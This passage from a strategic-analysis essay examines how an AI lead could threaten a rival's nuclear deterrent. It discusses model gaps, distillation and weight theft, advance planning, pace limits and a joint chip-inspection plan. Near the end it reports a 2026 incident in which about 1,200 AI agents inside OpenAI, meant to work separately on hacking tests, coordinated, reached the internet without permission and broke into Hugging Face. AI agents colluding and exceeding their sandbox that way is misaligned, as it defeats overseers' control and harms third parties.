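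Overlapping stages matters most when the race is close. If the leader's officials make all their decisions while the factories are running, automated construction finishes three months before dispersal. The rival can erase that lead by debating its response while it collects evidence. In the software case, overlap helps the rival more, because it can save six months of debate and the leader can save only three.

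Research speed changes the result less than the attention it gets would suggest. Even if research took no time at all, conventional construction would still take the leader 42 months. Research matters more when the other stages are short. If research took 17 months, as in the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the leader's software would not be ready for use until month 26, seven months after the rival's response.

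For hardware, building time matters most. If the leader spends six months on research and six on deciding, it would have to build and test everything in under nine months to be done before the rival finishes dispersing. For software, the outcome depends mainly on how soon the rival notices and how long the leader hesitates, and AI research doesn't affect either very directly.

### How large is the lead?

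These comparisons leave out any AI the rival has. A rival close behind could run similar software against its own forces and learn of the danger without a spy. In the software case, a rival four months behind could do this at month 10. Even if the result convinced it immediately, its response would not take effect until month 17, two months too late. Its own AI would let it respond in time only if it were less than two months behind.

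Most estimates put China further back than that. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind.

In July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who concluded that China had caught up.

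Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking, which is more relevant here. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American testing bodies had it attack a simulated corporate network in 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. When tested on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. So a rival can be nearly level on ordinary programming and still be well behind on hacking, the skill that would threaten the rival's own communications.

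Kimi K3 is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index. The gap in hacking was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A state with almost no AI industry, such as Russia, can therefore get a model less than a year behind the best closed ones for free, though it still needs chips to run it. This weakens the assumption that such a state would face the leader without advanced AI, at least while companies keep publishing their weights.

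It is unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to as much as nine months because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on copying. These comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Companies use new systems internally before releasing them, so the gap between each country's best systems could be larger or smaller.

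### Why a lead can grow, and how copying can end it

During an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months can produce an enormous gap in software quality even if the rival never slows down. Suppose both sides follow the path in Chan and colleagues' calculation, but the rival starts 4.5 months later, which is how long the first doubling of software quality takes. When the rival starts, the leader's software is twice as good. About 17 months after the leader started, the leader has completed nine doublings and the rival about four, so the leader's software is roughly 30 times as good. The rival is still 4.5 months behind, but the leader has completed about five doublings in the last 4.5 months.

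According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If scores rose ten times as fast, a rival just under three months behind the leader would trail by 33 points, which is the gap between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026).

A rival can close the gap by copying because it doesn't have to repeat the research. One method is distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a better one. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts cited in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said this was not the only explanation for China's progress. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic also blames unauthorised distillation, but Anthropic competes with the companies it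 accuses. Distillation also requires access to the better model, so if the leader kept its best systems for its own research, rivals would have no answers from them to train on.

Stealing the weights would be faster. A model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer that in a little over six hours. In the example above, a theft in month 17 would give the rival all nine of the leader's doublings at once.

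But a stolen model would quickly go out of date. If the same formula held, the leader would add more than three doublings in the following month, so the rival would have to keep stealing. The rival would also need enough chips. Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might keep it from competing even with the same models. A rival with a fifth of the leader's chips could run only about a fifth as many automated researchers.

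The chip shortage hurts the rival less if it only wants to protect its deterrent. Checking its own networks for flaws, or its launchers for patterns that could give them away, probably takes far fewer chips than leading the world in AI research. One well-timed theft could be enough to show the rival what it needs to hide.

### Deciding in advance

In the software case, the rival spends 18 of its 19 months noticing the buildup and deciding how to respond. It can decide faster by agreeing beforehand what it will do when certain evidence appears. If such a plan cuts the decision from six months to one, its response takes effect at month 14, a month before the leader can act.

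Chan and colleagues argue that governments should prepare in this way because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. They want governments to consider three things in particular:

- AI companies would report standard indicators to governments and outside auditors. These could include the share of research that AI does, the pace of improvement in algorithms, and how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and automated researchers.
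- Governments would prepare measures in advance and activate them when the evidence called for it. One possible measure is the power to pause particular AI research in a data centre.
- Governments would keep emergency plans for several kinds of crisis, including international conflict and a loss of human control over AI.

Reporting would mainly help the leader's own government, which would receive the reports. It might even lengthen the leader's head start by letting it plan sooner. The rival would react faster only if the two governments shared some of the indicators, and Chan and colleagues suggest international norms for reporting early warning signs. The leader may see little reason to share them unless it worries more about a frightened rival than a prepared one.

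Agreeing on a trigger would also be difficult. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligence explosion is hard to define precisely. METR's estimates for Anthropic vary so much by method that a plan set to take effect when progress doubled could already be in force or still be far from starting. Existing reporting rules either cover companies' internal research poorly or don't specify what companies must report.

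A government could also abuse these powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one, and unnecessary delays would postpone AI's benefits. The rival's main risk is a false alarm, which is tolerable if the plan only moves launchers and silences radios. But if the plan switched the country to launch on warning, a faulty benchmark could cause a nuclear crisis.

### Limiting the pace

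Governments could also give the rival time by slowing the leader. If limits stretched the leader's research from six months to 24, its software would be ready for use at month 33. Even if the rival moved no faster than before, it would have responded 14 months earlier.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), their suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

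Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A model could stay under the limit and still become far better at finding submarines or breaking into networks.

A limit that binds only American companies could also shrink their lead. If they halved their pace for a year while a rival seven months behind kept going as before, they would make six months' worth of progress and the rival would make 12, leaving a lead of one month. But the rival might slow down too if some of its progress depends on American work. A December 2026 post by tilmanr and Schaeffer, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separates China's homegrown capabilities from those it gets from the United States through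 distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. The real share from American sources is unknown, but if it were half of the rival's progress, and that half also slowed to half speed, the lead would shrink only to four months.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, the proposal behind *AI 2040*, avoids this problem by slowing both countries together. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it, the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. Both countries would then raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same time. Connections out of the data centres would be so slow that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades.

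The plan also covers factories, because countries with equal AI could still become unequal in power. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, America would gain a ninefold economic advantage in ten years. The two countries would therefore keep AI-driven growth inside special zones that both could monitor, which would make a surprise buildup with automated factories much harder.

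The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to get a decisive advantage. If so, the other side would have time even to build new forces. But the inspection technology would take another year or two to develop, and better algorithms would gradually make the hidden chips more dangerous. The agreement could also collapse, as the nuclear deal with Iran and the New START treaty between the United States and Russia did. Above all, Plan A assumes an unusually wise American government and would require a leader confident of winning to give up its lead.

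The two governments have taken a much smaller step. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel could be useful if an AI system did something that looked like an attack. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 case in which about 1,200 AI agents inside OpenAI were supposed to work separately on hacking tests. Instead, the agents coordinated, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If agents like these broke into a Chinese military network, Beijing might mistake the break-in for the start of a disarming strike, and Washington could use the channel to explain within hours.

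China would still need a reason to believe the explanation, since a government planning a real attack would give the same one. Each side would also have to admit embarrassing failures and reveal something about its most secret systems. The channel could help clear up an accident faster, but it would do little to help a rival notice a buildup the leader wanted to hide.
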